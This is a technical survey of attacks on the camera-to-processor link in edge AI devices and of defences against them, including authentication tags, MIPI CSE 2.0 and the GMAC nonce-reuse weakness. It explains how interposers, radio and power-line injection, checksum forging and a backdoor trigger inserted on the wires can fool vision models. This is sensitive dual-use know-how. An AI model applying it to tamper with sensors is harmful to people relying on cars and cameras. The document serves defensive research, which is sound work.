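# Defending the path between sensor and model in edge AI: secure sensor links, input integrity checks and tamper detection

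## How an image travels from the sensor to the model

Edge AI means running a machine-learning model on or near the device whose sensors feed it, instead of sending the data to a remote data centre. Cars, drones, phones and security cameras work this way. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, give the usual reasons for doing this: decisions come in real time, private data stay on the device, less data crosses the network, and the system keeps working offline.

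In most edge AI devices, the sensor and the processor are separate chips joined by a sensor link, which consists of wires and a protocol. The processor normally accepts whatever arrives over that link as what the sensor recorded. An attacker can exploit this by inserting an interposer, a small device that reads, alters or replaces the data passing through it. An attacker can also use electromagnetic injection, which couples a radio-frequency signal into the wires without touching them. Both attacks can change the model's input without changing the scene or the model. Defenders can protect the link with cryptography, test the incoming data for signs of manipulation, compare one sensor with another, or detect physical interference with the hardware. Most published work concerns cameras, so this section uses a single camera frame as its example.

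### From light to raw frame

A lens focuses the scene onto an image sensor, a chip with a grid of millions of photodiodes. Each photodiode builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. The charge does not indicate the light's colour, so the manufacturer lays a mosaic of tiny colour filters over the grid, one per pixel. The usual mosaic is the Bayer pattern, a repeating 2 × 2 block with one red filter, one blue and two green. One row runs blue, green, blue, green, and the next runs green, red, green, red. The data contain no colour labels, so the colour of each value can be determined only from its position. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad et al., 2024), a survey of the image pipeline in autonomous vehicles, notes that some automotive sensors have clear filters in place of several of the coloured ones.

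Many sensors also have optically black pixels, which a permanent cover keeps dark. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe them as otherwise identical to the other pixels. Heat and electronic noise give them a small positive value instead of the ideal zero, and the camera subtracts this baseline from the picture so that black areas look black.

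A typical sensor of this kind has a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows one after another, so one row is still collecting light while an earlier one is being read. An analogue-to-digital converter turns each pixel's charge into a number. Sony's *IMX219PQH5-C* datasheet, for a common phone sensor, lists 3,296 × 2,512 pixels, of which 3,280 × 2,464 form the image. The sensor's 10-bit converter gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1,023, up to 30 times a second. The result is a raw frame, with one colour value per pixel.

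Many sensors, however, correct defective pixels, crop the picture or merge several exposures before they output a "raw" image. The Sony chip also sets the black level in its own circuit, whereas the processor does this in Zhang and colleagues' system. Where the black level is set matters for any defence that needs to read the covered pixels.

### Packets on the link

The most common protocol for the next step is Camera Serial Interface 2 (CSI-2), from the MIPI Alliance, an industry body that standardises connections inside phones and other devices. CSI-2 dates from 2005, and the MIPI Alliance's *Current Specifications* page lists version 4.2, from December 2025, as the newest. The protocol typically sends an image one line at a time. Texas Instruments' *MIPI CSI-2 Frame Break Down* (2026) gives the order of the packets, and *CSI-2*, a reference page from the test equipment maker NI, describes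 their fields.

| Part of the frame | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Frame start | 32-bit short packet | Marks the beginning of an image |
| Line packet: header | 32 bits | Type of data, number of the data stream, length of the payload, error-correcting code |
| Line packet: payload | Varies | The pixel values of one image line |
| Line packet: footer | 16 bits | Checksum of the payload |
| (further line packets) | | One for each remaining line |
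| Frame end | 32-bit short packet | Marks the end of the image |

Each line from the Sony sensor has 3,280 pixels at 10 bits each, or 4,100 bytes, and the packet's header and footer add 6 more. A full frame takes 2,464 of these packets, or about 10 megabytes. The chip's four data lanes can carry about 3 gigabits per second, and 30 frames a second use roughly 2.4 of that. Any defence that processes every byte must keep up with this rate, often on a sensor with little power to spare.

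CSI-2 defines the packets and leaves the electrical signalling to a lower layer. In the widely used D-PHY version of that layer, each bit travels as a voltage difference between two wires, so interference that shifts both wires equally cancels out. *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* (Oyama, Okura and colleagues, 2023) gives the difference as 0.2 volts. Between lines of the image, the wires return to a low-power state and carry no image data.

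### From the receiver to the model

A receiver circuit at the processor's end reassembles the lines and checks them for errors. According to Microchip's *Error Detection* page, one such receiver monitors for frames or lines out of sequence, a frame start without a matching end, a wrong checksum and a damaged header. The response to an error depends on the product. For *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) read the driver code of the Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer used in much of this research, and confirmed with its engineers that the chip discards the faulty line, sets a flag in a status register, and writes the next good line in the missing line's place. The incomplete frame then continues through the pipeline. Because the Bayer rows alternate, a single lost line gives every later row the wrong colours.

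The receiver writes the raw frame into a buffer in memory. When the frame-end packet arrives, the image signal processor (ISP) takes over: it reads the buffer, turns the raw frame into a full-colour image and, as engineers at Raspberry Pi explain, writes the result back to memory. Its central step is demosaicing, which estimates the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked. In the simplest method the green value at a red pixel is the average of its four green neighbours:

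G = (G_above + G_below + G_left + G_right) / 4

The image signal processor (ISP) can spread one altered value in the raw frame into the pixels around it. It also corrects the white balance, colours and brightness curve, in an order that varies by manufacturer. It often crops or shrinks the picture and stores each value in fewer bits.

Software then resizes the image to the size the model expects. In their classification experiments, Oyama and colleagues used colour images of 120 × 120 pixels, or 43,200 numbers, whereas the Sony sensor starts from about 8 million. Much of the fine detail in a raw frame, including the faint noise characteristic of a particular sensor, is lost before the model runs.

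### The control channel and other links

A separate two-way connection, the camera control interface, lets the processor configure the sensor. It usually runs over I2C, a slow two-wire bus that many kinds of chip share, although CSI-2 version 3.0 and later can also carry it on one of the data lanes. The commands in MIPI Alliance's *Camera Command Set* cover settings such as resolution, frame rate and exposure time. The image and control channels form a loop in which software measures the brightness of recent frames and sends back a new exposure time. *Overview of security problems for CMOS Image Sensors for Automotive* (Ideguchi, 2025) lists altered I2C commands as a separate threat. False settings can spoil an image before the first packet leaves the sensor.

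CSI-2 suits short distances inside a device, and other links are common elsewhere. USB cameras usually contain their own ISP and send processed, often compressed, pictures. Cars use serial links such as A-PHY, FPD-Link and GMSL, in which one chip packs the camera's output to send over a long cable and a second chip unpacks it at the far end. An A-PHY cable can be up to 15 metres long, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2* page. In an Ethernet camera, a bridge chip beside the sensor puts the image data into ordinary network frames.

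### Why the ordinary link gives no security

Standard CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates pixel data, as Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away*, a proposal for cameras that sign their pictures. Anyone with access to the wires can therefore read the image, and an attacker who can produce well-formed packets can supply a different one.

The checksum does not help. It is a cyclic redundancy check: the sensor treats the bits of a line as one long polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and sends the 16-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares. Random damage to a line gets past this about once in 65,536 times, which is good protection against a noisy cable. But the divisor is the same in every CSI-2 device and the calculation involves no secret, so an interposer can change the pixels, work out the new remainder and write it into the footer. It does not even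 need the whole line. If *x* is the original data, *d* marks the bits that the attacker flips, and ⊕ stands for flipping, then

CRC(x ⊕ d) = CRC(x) ⊕ c(d)

where *c(d)* depends only on the flipped bits and their position in the line. The attacker can calculate the correction to the checksum in advance, without knowing what the camera will see. Researchers have altered images on such links in practice, and since 2024 the MIPI Alliance has offered companion specifications that add keyed protection, but a plain CSI-2 connection has none of it.

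What a protected link would have to provide comes down to a few standard ideas from cryptography.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the data | A tap on a nursery camera's cable yields only scrambled bits |
| Integrity | Any alteration in transit comes to light | Erasing a pedestrian from a frame makes the check fail |
| Authenticity | The data come from the expected source | The processor rejects a flawless video that a laptop feeds into the camera socket |
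| Freshness | The data are new | Last night's recording of an empty corridor fails tonight |
| Authentication tag | A short value computed from the data and a secret key | An interposer that changes a line cannot compute the matching tag |
| Session key | A secret key that sensor and processor agree on for one period of operation | A car and its camera set up a new key each time the car starts |

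Checksums and authentication tags are both short values attached to data, and both reveal accidental damage, but only someone with the secret key can compute a valid tag. A tag by itself proves integrity and authenticity but not freshness, because a recorded frame keeps its valid tag and can be sent again, which is called replay. The usual remedy, which Jang also adopts, is to include a frame counter in the data that the tag covers and reject any frame whose number has already been received. A tag also does not provide confidentiality, since a frame with a valid tag can still be readable by anyone.

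### Measuring a detector

A tag check either passes or fails. Many other defences are statistical. They compute a score *s* from the incoming data, such as how far the optically black pixels stray from their normal level, and raise an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold *θ*. These defences can therefore raise an alarm on untampered data or miss an attack.

False alarm rate = Pr(s > θ, given a genuine input)

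Missed attack rate = Pr(s ≤ θ, given an attacked input)

If a security camera flags 2 of 100 ordinary frames, its false alarm rate is 2%. A manipulated frame that it doesn't flag is a missed attack. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the missed attack rate. Zhang and colleagues' best equal error rate, for a detector based on optically black pixels, is 0.027. At that threshold, the detector flags 27 of every 1,000 genuine inputs and misses 27 of every 1,000 attacked ones.

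That is a strong result for comparing detectors, but the threshold behind it would be a poor setting for a product. A camera that judged each of its 30 frames per second separately at this threshold would raise about 49 false alarms a minute. A designer would choose a higher threshold or require several suspicious frames in a row, and the equal error rate does not measure how many attacks would then get through.

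### Who can reach the hardware

Unlike a data-centre server, which sits behind locked doors and layers of network protection, an edge device may hang on a lamp post or stand overnight in a street. Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by their level of access: those who can only choose inputs and watch outputs, those who control the software, those who hold the device, and laboratories that can open the chips. They are mainly concerned with theft of the model. Tampering with an unprotected sensor link can be easier than stealing the model, because the attacker needs only some time with physical access to the cable, not the model's weights or any key.

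Regulators already treat this access as realistic for cars. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024) point out in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements* that the example vulnerabilities in United Nations Regulation 155 include added hardware that intercepts data, unauthorised replacement sensors and manipulated sensor data. By July 2024, the regulation was binding for road vehicles sold in 64 countries.

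Potential attackers differ widely in how much time and access they have. A passer-by has the least. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can place a transmitter on or near an unattended car or surveillance camera but has no time to open it. Oyama and colleagues describe a customer of a car-sharing service who connects a device to the camera link, returns the car, and triggers the device by radio when someone else is driving. A repairer has a legitimate reason to open the housing and can fit a counterfeit sensor. A thief can take as long as they need to dismantle one unit, then use what they learn to attack others of the same model.

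Owners are the difficult case because they may want to feed false input to their own devices. Jang gives the example of a person who feeds generated video into a phone's camera connector so that the phone will sign it as a genuine recording. Such an attacker has permanent, lawful possession of the device, can buy spares to practise on, and will not report the tampering.

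## Where an attacker can insert false data, and what has been shown

A false image can enter the path at four places. An attacker can disturb the analogue circuits before the sensor turns charge into numbers, alter the digital data on the link, swap the sensor for another device, or change the image in the processor's memory after it arrives. Each defence covers only part of this path, so which defence can detect an attack depends largely on where the false image enters.

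If the sensor chip adds an authentication tag to every frame, the processor can detect any change made to the frame on the wires. The tag cannot reveal a disturbance in the analogue circuits, because the sensor then computes a valid tag over data that is already wrong. It also does not protect the frame once the processor has checked the tag and moved the frame into ordinary memory. A counterfeit sensor has no key and cannot produce a valid tag, but this blocks it only if the processor rejects frames without one.

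### Overwriting pixels on the wires

A group at Ritsumeikan University in Japan has published a series of attacks on the sensor link. In *Experimental Study of Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2022) wired a device to the data lines between a camera and a Raspberry Pi. The device lets most of each frame through unchanged but briefly overpowers the sensor's signal, leaving a small patch of false pixels at a fixed place in the picture.

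The patch acts as a trigger for a backdoor in the model. An attacker plants the backdoor by adding pictures that contain the patch, with a false label, to the training data. The finished model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the patch appears. In the 2022 experiment, which used handwritten digits, inserting the patch on the link produced the chosen answer 91% of the time, against 18% for conventional tampering with the input image. The rates differ because the model learned to recognise the patch in one position. A sticker on a real object shifts around the picture as the camera moves, while a patch inserted on the wires stays in the same place.

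In 2023, Oyama and colleagues extended the attack to traffic signs. They trained a classifier on 39,209 pictures, 2,000 of which carried a mark and the label "speed limit 120 km/h". The mark covered 80 × 80 pixels in the corner of the raw frame and shrank to 8 × 8 in the model's input. They then pointed a camera at pictures of signs, 430 times without the attack and 420 times with it. Under attack, the model classified a stop sign and a 50 km/h sign as 120 km/h signs.

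The paper gives conflicting figures for this test. The abstract reports 83% attack success and 91% accuracy on untouched pictures, while the results section reports 91% success and 83% accuracy, and the conclusion puts success at 92%. The results section is probably right, since it explains why accuracy fell so far below the simulated figure. By any of these figures, the attack worked at least 83% of the time. When the team printed the mark on the sign pictures and photographed them, the attack worked 11% of the time.

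To use a backdoor, an attacker must reach the training data or replace the model, as well as gain access to the camera. Oyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Examples Created by Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*, instead attacked an ordinary model with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, calculated changes that make a model give a wrong answer. They calculated changes at several places in the picture of a particular traffic sign, affecting 5.2% to 5.5% of the image in simulation. When they injected the changes on the link, a Raspberry Pi misread the sign. The attacker has to prepare the pattern in advance for a sign that the car will pass. A more robust pattern still worked when the sign's position and size in the picture varied slightly.

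Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, also attacked the camera's data lane, using a few thin strips of light. They started from a weakness of most adversarial examples, that the pattern has to be added to a stored picture beforehand. Injecting it on the link puts it into live video.

Other camera links are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The older parallel camera interface sends the bits of each pixel side by side, and an implant a few millimetres across, hidden on the circuit board, can alter chosen pixels as they pass. With a USB camera, an attacker can put a small computer in the cable to read the real camera's frames, add a pattern to each one and send them to the host while posing as an ordinary camera. With Ethernet cameras, an attacker can send false frames over the network.

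### Why the checksum did not stop the overwriting attack

The Ritsumeikan results are hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that a Raspberry Pi discards faulty lines. The Ritsumeikan team attacked a Raspberry Pi, so the device should have discarded the marked lines and the mark in them.

The attack device probably did not forge the checksums. An interposer can calculate a checksum correction in advance if the bits it will flip are known, but this device overwrites bits, and which ones change depends on the camera image. Oyama and colleagues also found that some original bits survive, depending on how well the attack signal lines up with the picture signal. To send a correct checksum, the device would have to read the finished line and calculate a new one, and they describe no such step. Nearly all of the roughly 80 marked lines in each frame must therefore have arrived with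 a wrong checksum.

The paper never mentions the checksum, so any explanation is a guess. The most likely is that the receiver treats damage to a line's header differently from damage to its pixels. Jiang and colleagues write that the chip skips lines with multiple or uncorrectable bit errors. That description fits the header better than the pixels, because the header has an error-correcting code that can repair a small error and the pixels have only a checksum, which can't. The Ritsumeikan signal hit only a patch of pixels, so if the headers arrived intact, the chip may have kept the lines and just recorded an error. The interference in *GlitchHiker* lasted long enough to knock out whole lines, and probably damaged headers too. The two teams also used different Raspberry Pi models, which alone could explain the difference.

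Nobody appears to have tested whether a receiver rejects a line with a bad checksum, so designers should not assume that it does, even where the documentation lists checksum errors among the things the chip monitors.

### Making the receiver lose lines

Jiang and colleagues used a nearby transmitter to corrupt lines of the image in transit, without connecting to the camera. The receiver's handling of the errors then damaged the image further.

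The receiver leaves no gap for a lost line, so every later line moves up by one. After *k* lost lines, row *r* of the buffer holds row *r* + *k* of the sensor. The colours still match their positions if *k* is even, but if *k* is odd, the image signal processor (ISP) reads green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green.

| Row in the buffer | Colours the ISP expects | If line 2 is lost | If lines 2 and 5 are lost |
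|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue-green | Line 1, correct | Line 1, correct |
| 2 | Green-red | Line 3, wrong | Line 3, wrong |
| 3 | Blue-green | Line 4, wrong | Line 4, wrong |
| 4 | Green-red | Line 5, wrong | Line 6, correct |
| 5 | Blue-green | Line 6, wrong | Line 7, correct |
| 6 | Green-red | Line 7, wrong | Line 8, correct |

A second lost line therefore ends the discoloured band that the first one starts. By choosing when to interfere, the attacker sets the position, width and number of bands. The bands usually look purple, because green values tend to be the highest in a raw frame and the swap assigns them to red and blue. Black, white and grey areas keep their appearance because their three colour values are equal, so a grey road would change much less than a green hedge.

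Lost lines also leave the frame short. The receiver does not clear its buffer between frames, so the bottom rows still hold part of an earlier picture. If the packet that marks the end of the frame is also lost, the receiver keeps writing and fills the gap with lines from the next frame. Neither effect is noticeable when only a few lines are lost.

All eight cameras the team tested were vulnerable, including the five in sealed cases: two dashboard cameras, a home security camera, a door-entry system and a phone. The maximum distance at which the attack worked ranged from 1.5 centimetres for the door-entry system to 8.2 centimetres for a bare Raspberry Pi camera. Reaching the 30 centimetres that the paper highlights required a directional antenna.

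To measure the effect on models, the team used three cameras to film 100 street pictures on a monitor and injected a single band into each frame. The attack succeeded on 98.5% of the pictures against Faster R-CNN, the most vulnerable of four object detectors, and on 82.7% against the least vulnerable. In the two face tests, the higher success rate was 80.4%, against a detector called Facenet.

However, an attack counted as successful if at least one object or face disappeared, appeared or changed its label, which is a lenient criterion because a street picture may contain many objects. Averaged over the four object detectors, 77.2% of attacks hid at least one object, 60.0% created at least one and 27.8% changed at least one label. With faces, 63.4% of attacks hid at least one and 15.0% created at least one. The attacker did not choose which object would be affected.

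The team did manage some targeted attacks. They simulated the bands on recorded pictures, searched for a pattern that produced the result they wanted, and then reproduced it by radio. They hid a particular truck and made a detector read a traffic light as a stop sign. These were selected examples in an ideal set-up, and changes in the camera's exposure could spoil the result. To do the same to a moving car, an attacker would need access to its live pictures and would have to recalculate the pattern for each scene.

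### Disturbing the signal before it becomes digital

The purple bands depend on lost packets, which a receiver can detect and count. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced a different effect that involves no packet loss. With an antenna about 5 centimetres from a Raspberry Pi camera's cable, they covered the picture with semi-transparent red, green and blue stripes. They think it highly likely that the signal acts directly on the sensor's pixels, but they haven't established the mechanism. If they are right, the sensor digitises the disturbed values and sends them in valid packets, so checksums and authentication tags would still match.

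They photographed 93 street scenes displayed on a screen, with and without the attack, and ran six object detectors on the photographs. The share of real objects detected fell by 16 to 21 percentage points in four small YOLO models, by 4 points in DETR and by less than 1 point in Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN had suffered most from the purple bands, so a model's resistance to one kind of interference is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

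An attacker can insert more detailed false images than stripes into the output of a CCD sensor. CCD is an older design, still common in microscopes, factories and some security cameras, that passes the charge from one pixel after another through a shared output. The signal travels a long way in analogue form, and radio interference can lighten or darken chosen pixels as they pass. In *GhostShot* (2025), Ren, Jiang and colleagues used this to inject grey or colour pictures of their choice into 15 commercial CCD cameras in their original metal cases.

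In one test, Ren and colleagues added flames to pictures without a fire and disguised the fire in pictures that had one. This reduced the fire detectors' accuracy from between 0.77 and 0.83 to between 0.15 and 0.21, while guessing would score about 0.5. They also injected working QR codes, and images of cars and pedestrians that detectors accepted in at least 96% of dark scenes. The antenna was 7 centimetres from the camera in these tests, and the effect weakened with distance. They saw no similar effect in CMOS sensors, the type found in phones and most modern cameras.

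A building's wiring can carry the interference much further. Jiang, Ji and colleagues, in *PowerRadio* (2025), put a signal on the ground wire of a mains socket, which caused stripes in the picture from any camera on the same wiring. They used eight surveillance cameras from five brands to film a person entering a room. Depending on the camera, Facenet failed to find the face in 59.7% to 99.0% of frames, and the object detector YOLOv8 missed the person in 75.5% to 100%. The most resistant camera, a Panasonic, had built-in noise reduction. With another camera, the attack still worked in 97% of frames over 15 metres of wire.

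The attack works on analogue video travelling along a cable to a recorder, so it does not carry over directly to a camera with a digital link. For ethical reasons, the team tested it on a mock household circuit with its own power supply instead of in a live building. The same method also put spoken commands into microphones and false readings into distance sensors, and a disturbed wheel-speed sensor made a simulated car lose control of its speed.

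*CamPI* (2026) describes injection through the camera's power supply. This attack also produces stripes, but an optimisation procedure chooses their pattern to fool a particular classifier, with or without knowledge of the model's internals. The paper reports simulations on seven classifiers and physical injection experiments.

### Replacing the sensor, or changing the picture after it arrives

An attacker can plug in a substitute device that uses the right protocol and responds to the processor's commands, without having to overcome the real sensor's signal. Researchers have published less on substitution than on interference, perhaps because it poses less of a scientific problem, as nothing prevents it on an ordinary link. In one demonstration, a USB device that identified itself as an infrared camera got past Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login.

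An attack can both alter the link and replace the sensor. The small computer in a USB cable reads the real camera and then impersonates it. The Ritsumeikan device, by contrast, leaves the original sensor connected and working, so a check of the sensor's identity at start-up would find the genuine part and fail to detect the attack.

Attacks after reception need no hardware, but they need a way into the device's software. Kühr and colleagues include several in their survey of attacks on vehicle cameras. Some exploit the step that shrinks the picture to the model's input size. Simple resizing methods use only some of the original pixels, so an attacker who alters those can make a picture that looks normal at full size but becomes a different one when the software shrinks it. Other attacks add calculated noise to the finished picture or delay the software that analyses it. A tag that the processor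 checked and removed at the end of the link would not reveal any of these attacks.

### How realistic the access is

Kühr and colleagues also rated the risk of 35 published attacks with ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They scored the impact *I* of each attack and its feasibility *F* from 1 to 4. Feasibility depends on the equipment and expertise required, knowledge of the target, and how close the attacker must get. The two scores combine into a risk *R* from 1 to 5:

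R = max(1, round(5 × I × F / 16))

One of the attacks injects manipulated image data into the connection between camera and processor. Its impact is major (3), but its feasibility is only 1 because it needs several pieces of custom-built equipment, more than one expert and access within 10 centimetres. The formula gives 0.94, which rounds to 1, the lowest risk rating. Electromagnetic injection into a CCD sensor has a risk rating of 3, because its impact is severe and the attacker can be up to a metre away. Attacks rated 5, the highest risk, include shining a laser at a traffic light to confuse a car's recognition system, which works from 10 metres or more and requires no knowledge of the car.

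This ranking is sensible for a stranger attacking a car in the street. Someone who can reach the camera cable unobserved could do other kinds of harm with less effort, and a laser or a sticker is far easier to try. But the low score depends on two assumptions that often fail in other settings.

The survey of autonomous vehicles bases its ratings partly on the assumption that attackers have difficulty getting close to the device. But an owner who wants a phone to sign a fake video, a repairer, or a thief who has stolen a drone already has the device in hand. The ratings should therefore not be applied to devices whose owner may be the attacker.

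Only the first attacker needs experts and laboratory equipment. After that, someone can build the device in quantity and sell it to people who don't understand how it works. Jiang and colleagues started with laboratory signal generators, then built a battery-powered, Bluetooth-controlled version less than 15 centimetres long for under $40. When stuck to the back of a car's dashboard camera, it made the detector miss cars, report a person who wasn't there and label a car as a truck. Published experiments attacking the wires still rely on laboratory equipment, and the pocket-sized version that a car-sharing customer might leave behind has only been proposed.

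Among attacks through software, the two that exploit resizing get a rating of 3 and one that adds calculated noise gets a 4. Two others get a 1, partly because the attacker must first break into the system.

Researchers staged all the demonstrations described here on equipment they controlled. Owners of phones, webcams and Raspberry Pi cameras had complained online of purple stripes for years before *GlitchHiker* explained them, but those cases were accidental interference. A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety, because an ordinary link keeps no record that could show a frame was altered. The security case for protecting the link therefore rests on which attacks are possible and who has access, since there is no reliable count of past attacks yet.

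| Insertion point | Access needed | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue circuits, CMOS sensor | Antenna about 5 cm from the cable | Coloured stripes without packet loss; all six detectors found fewer objects (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Analogue circuits, CCD sensor | Antenna 7 cm from the camera in the main tests | Pictures of the attacker's choice; fire detectors mostly wrong (Ren and colleagues) |
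| Analogue circuits, through ground wiring | A socket on the same wiring, up to 15 m away | Stripes that hid people from detectors (Jiang and colleagues, *PowerRadio*) |
| Analogue circuits, through the power supply | The camera's power supply | Stripes calculated to fool classifiers (*CamPI*) |
| Digital link, wired, with a backdoored model | The data wires, and the training data or model | Chosen wrong answer in 91% of digit tests (Oyama and colleagues) |
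| Digital link, wired, with an ordinary model | The data wires | Misread traffic sign (Oyama and colleagues); injected light strips (Liu and colleagues) |
| Digital link, by radio | Transmitter within 1.5 to 8.2 cm, or 30 cm with a directional antenna | Lost lines and purple bands; objects hidden, created or relabelled (Jiang and colleagues, *GlitchHiker*) |
| Substituted sensor | The camera's connector or a USB port | False camera accepted by a face login |
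| Software or memory after reception | Usually an earlier break-in | Pictures that change when resized, calculated noise, delays (Kühr and colleagues) |

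## Authentication tags and encryption on the sensor link

The sensor can add authentication tags to the image data to expose changes made on the link. It computes the tags with a session key that it and the processor agree on when the device starts, before any pixels are sent.

### How the processor checks a frame

The sensor can protect each line of the image as a separate message, or treat the whole frame as one message. Either way, the steps are the same:

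1. The sensor gives the message a number one higher than the last.
2. It feeds this counter, the message's header and the pixels into a keyed algorithm, and sends the resulting tag with the data.
3. The processor runs the same calculation on what it received, using its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, it rejects the message.
4. If the tags match, the processor compares the counter with the last one it accepted, and rejects the message unless the new number is higher.

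The sensor's calculation is

T = MAC(K, counter ‖ header ‖ pixels)

where *T* is the tag, *K* is the session key, MAC is the keyed algorithm (a message authentication code) and ‖ joins the pieces end to end.

An interposer cannot replay an old frame with a new counter value, because the tag also covers the counter. Tags would expose the false patches that Oyama and colleagues wrote onto the data wires, and the missing lines that Jiang and colleagues caused with radio interference. But the processor could only reject a frame with missing lines, not restore it, so the radio attack could still deprive it of usable images.

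A restart usually resets the counter to zero, so if the old key stayed in use, frames recorded before the restart would look new. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) solves this for small readings such as those from an accelerometer. At each start-up, its hardware draws a 96-bit random number and combines it with a 32-bit sequence number. A packet from before the restart fails the check because the random number has changed. In a camera, a new session key at every start has the same effect.

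A rising counter proves the order of the data but not their age, as Noori and Shepherd point out. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and an interposer buffers them and forwards them at 29 a second, then after 30 seconds the model receives frames that are a second old, although every tag is valid and every counter is in order. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that second. The processor can detect the delay by comparing frame numbers with its own clock.

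### Why encryption alone is not enough

Encryption hides the picture from someone who taps the cable, but does not by itself stop them from changing it. AES-CTR, a common way to encrypt video, shows why. AES is the standard encryption algorithm, and CTR stands for counter mode. The sensor encrypts a series of counter values to produce a keystream, a run of random-looking bits, and uses it to flip bits of the image:

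encrypted data = pixels ⊕ keystream

The processor generates the same keystream and flips the same bits back. Pisipati and Elias's *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation* gives a worked example in hexadecimal, where two digits stand for one byte. The first data byte is 00 and the first keystream byte is 8e, so the encrypted byte is 8e. If an interposer flips the top bit, 8e becomes 0e, and the processor decrypts it to 80. If the byte is an 8-bit brightness value, the interposer has changed black (0) to mid-grey (128) without the key.

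An attacker who can guess the original pixels, such as those of a black night sky, can replace them with any image by flipping the bits that differ. With some other kinds of encryption, tampering produces random noise instead of a chosen value, but the processor still receives the pixels without warning. *YAVIN* (2026), a proposed design for secure processing inside memory chips, notes that the usual encryption for computer memory has this limitation and needs separate protection against alteration and replay.

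### How a repeated nonce breaks GMAC

GMAC, one of the most common tag algorithms for fast links, needs a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. It computes the tag in two parts:

T = GHASH_H(data) ⊕ E_K(nonce)

GHASH treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret value *H*, derived from the key. The second part, *E_K*, encrypts the nonce with AES to make a mask that hides the hash. In one of Pisipati and Elias's examples, the hash begins 82565da2 and the mask fc2c2160, which combine to give a tag beginning 7e7a7cc2.

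If a sensor uses the same nonce for two lines, *A* and *B*, their masks are identical and cancel out:

T_A ⊕ T_B = GHASH_H(A) ⊕ GHASH_H(B)

An attacker tapping an unencrypted link can read both lines and both tags, so *H* is the only unknown. A line of 1,920 pixels at 12 bits fills 180 blocks of 128 bits, so the equation has roughly 180 solutions at most, and the attacker can find the right one by trying them on the link. Until the key changes, the attacker can then alter any genuine line and correct its tag as they would a checksum. If the sensor also encrypts with AES-CTR, a repeated nonce repeats the keystream too, and combining the two encrypted lines reveals how the pictures differ.

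For this reason, a camera should build its nonces from counters that never repeat a value under the same key. In Pisipati and Elias's example, the nonce appears to contain a 16-bit frame number and a 24-bit extension. At 30 frames a second, the frame number alone would repeat after 36 minutes, but the two together would not repeat for more than 1,000 years.

CMAC needs no nonce, so it cannot fail in this way. It encrypts the first block of data, mixes the result into the second block, encrypts that, and continues to the end. Because each step depends on the previous result, CMAC is harder to speed up than GMAC, which can process many blocks at once.

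### What the MIPI standard offers

MIPI's Camera Service Extensions (CSE) add such protection to CSI-2. Version 1.0 dealt with accidental faults and used no cryptographic keys. MIPI Alliance's *CSE adds functional safety to automotive image sensor data streams* lists that version's main features as a 32-bit checksum, a frame counter and a message counter that shows when transmission has stopped. Version 2.0, from April 2024, added authentication tags and optional encryption.

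A manufacturer first chooses how to carry the tags. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* describes two methods:

- **Service Extensions Packet (SEP)** adds a header and footer to each packet. The sensor can send a tag for every message, for every type of data in the frame, or for the frame as a whole.
- **Frame-Based Service Extensions Data (FSED)** adds up to three extra packets to each frame. It is simpler, but it can protect only whole frames.

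The manufacturer also chooses the algorithms. The "efficiency" suite uses AES-CMAC without encryption and suits sensors with little spare circuitry, typically those running below 2 gigabits per second. The "performance" suite uses AES-GMAC with optional AES-CTR encryption and suits faster sensors with dedicated security circuits. Both allow keys of 128 or 256 bits.

However, a cheap sensor that supports only CMAC may not work with every processor. According to Pisipati and Elias, the specification requires at least AES-GMAC with a 128-bit key and a 128-bit tag, and the main security profiles leave out CMAC.

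The two chips also agree on how much of the picture to protect. Pisipati and Elias list these variants, along with a slot for manufacturers' own schemes:

| Variant | Protection against changes | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| SV-1 | Whole frame | Yes |
| SV-2 | Whole frame | No |
| SV-3 | Some lines, in a regular pattern | No |
| SV-4 | Some blocks of pixels, in a regular pattern | No |
| SV-5 | None | No |

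A camera can therefore support CSE 2.0 and still send pictures that anyone can alter, so a buyer needs to know which variant it uses.

### What the tags cost in bandwidth

A camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 746 megabits per second. Each line holds 23,040 bits, so a 128-bit tag per line adds 0.56% to the data, not counting the extra headers. One tag per frame adds about 0.0005%.

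With one tag per frame, the processor cannot check anything until the frame ends, up to 33 milliseconds after it began. This delay matters little if the image signal processor (ISP) waits for the complete frame anyway, as on the Raspberry Pi. It matters more if the ISP processes lines as they arrive, because false pixels may already be in the pipeline when the check fails. With one tag per line, the processor can check each line within about 31 microseconds and tell which lines are wrong.

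Shorter tags would save some bandwidth but would be easier to guess. An attacker who sends false lines with random tags gets 32,400 guesses a second at this resolution. The tag lengths below are illustrative, not options from the CSE specification.

| Tag length | Average time to guess, one tag per line | Average time to guess, one tag per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 37 hours | 4.5 years |
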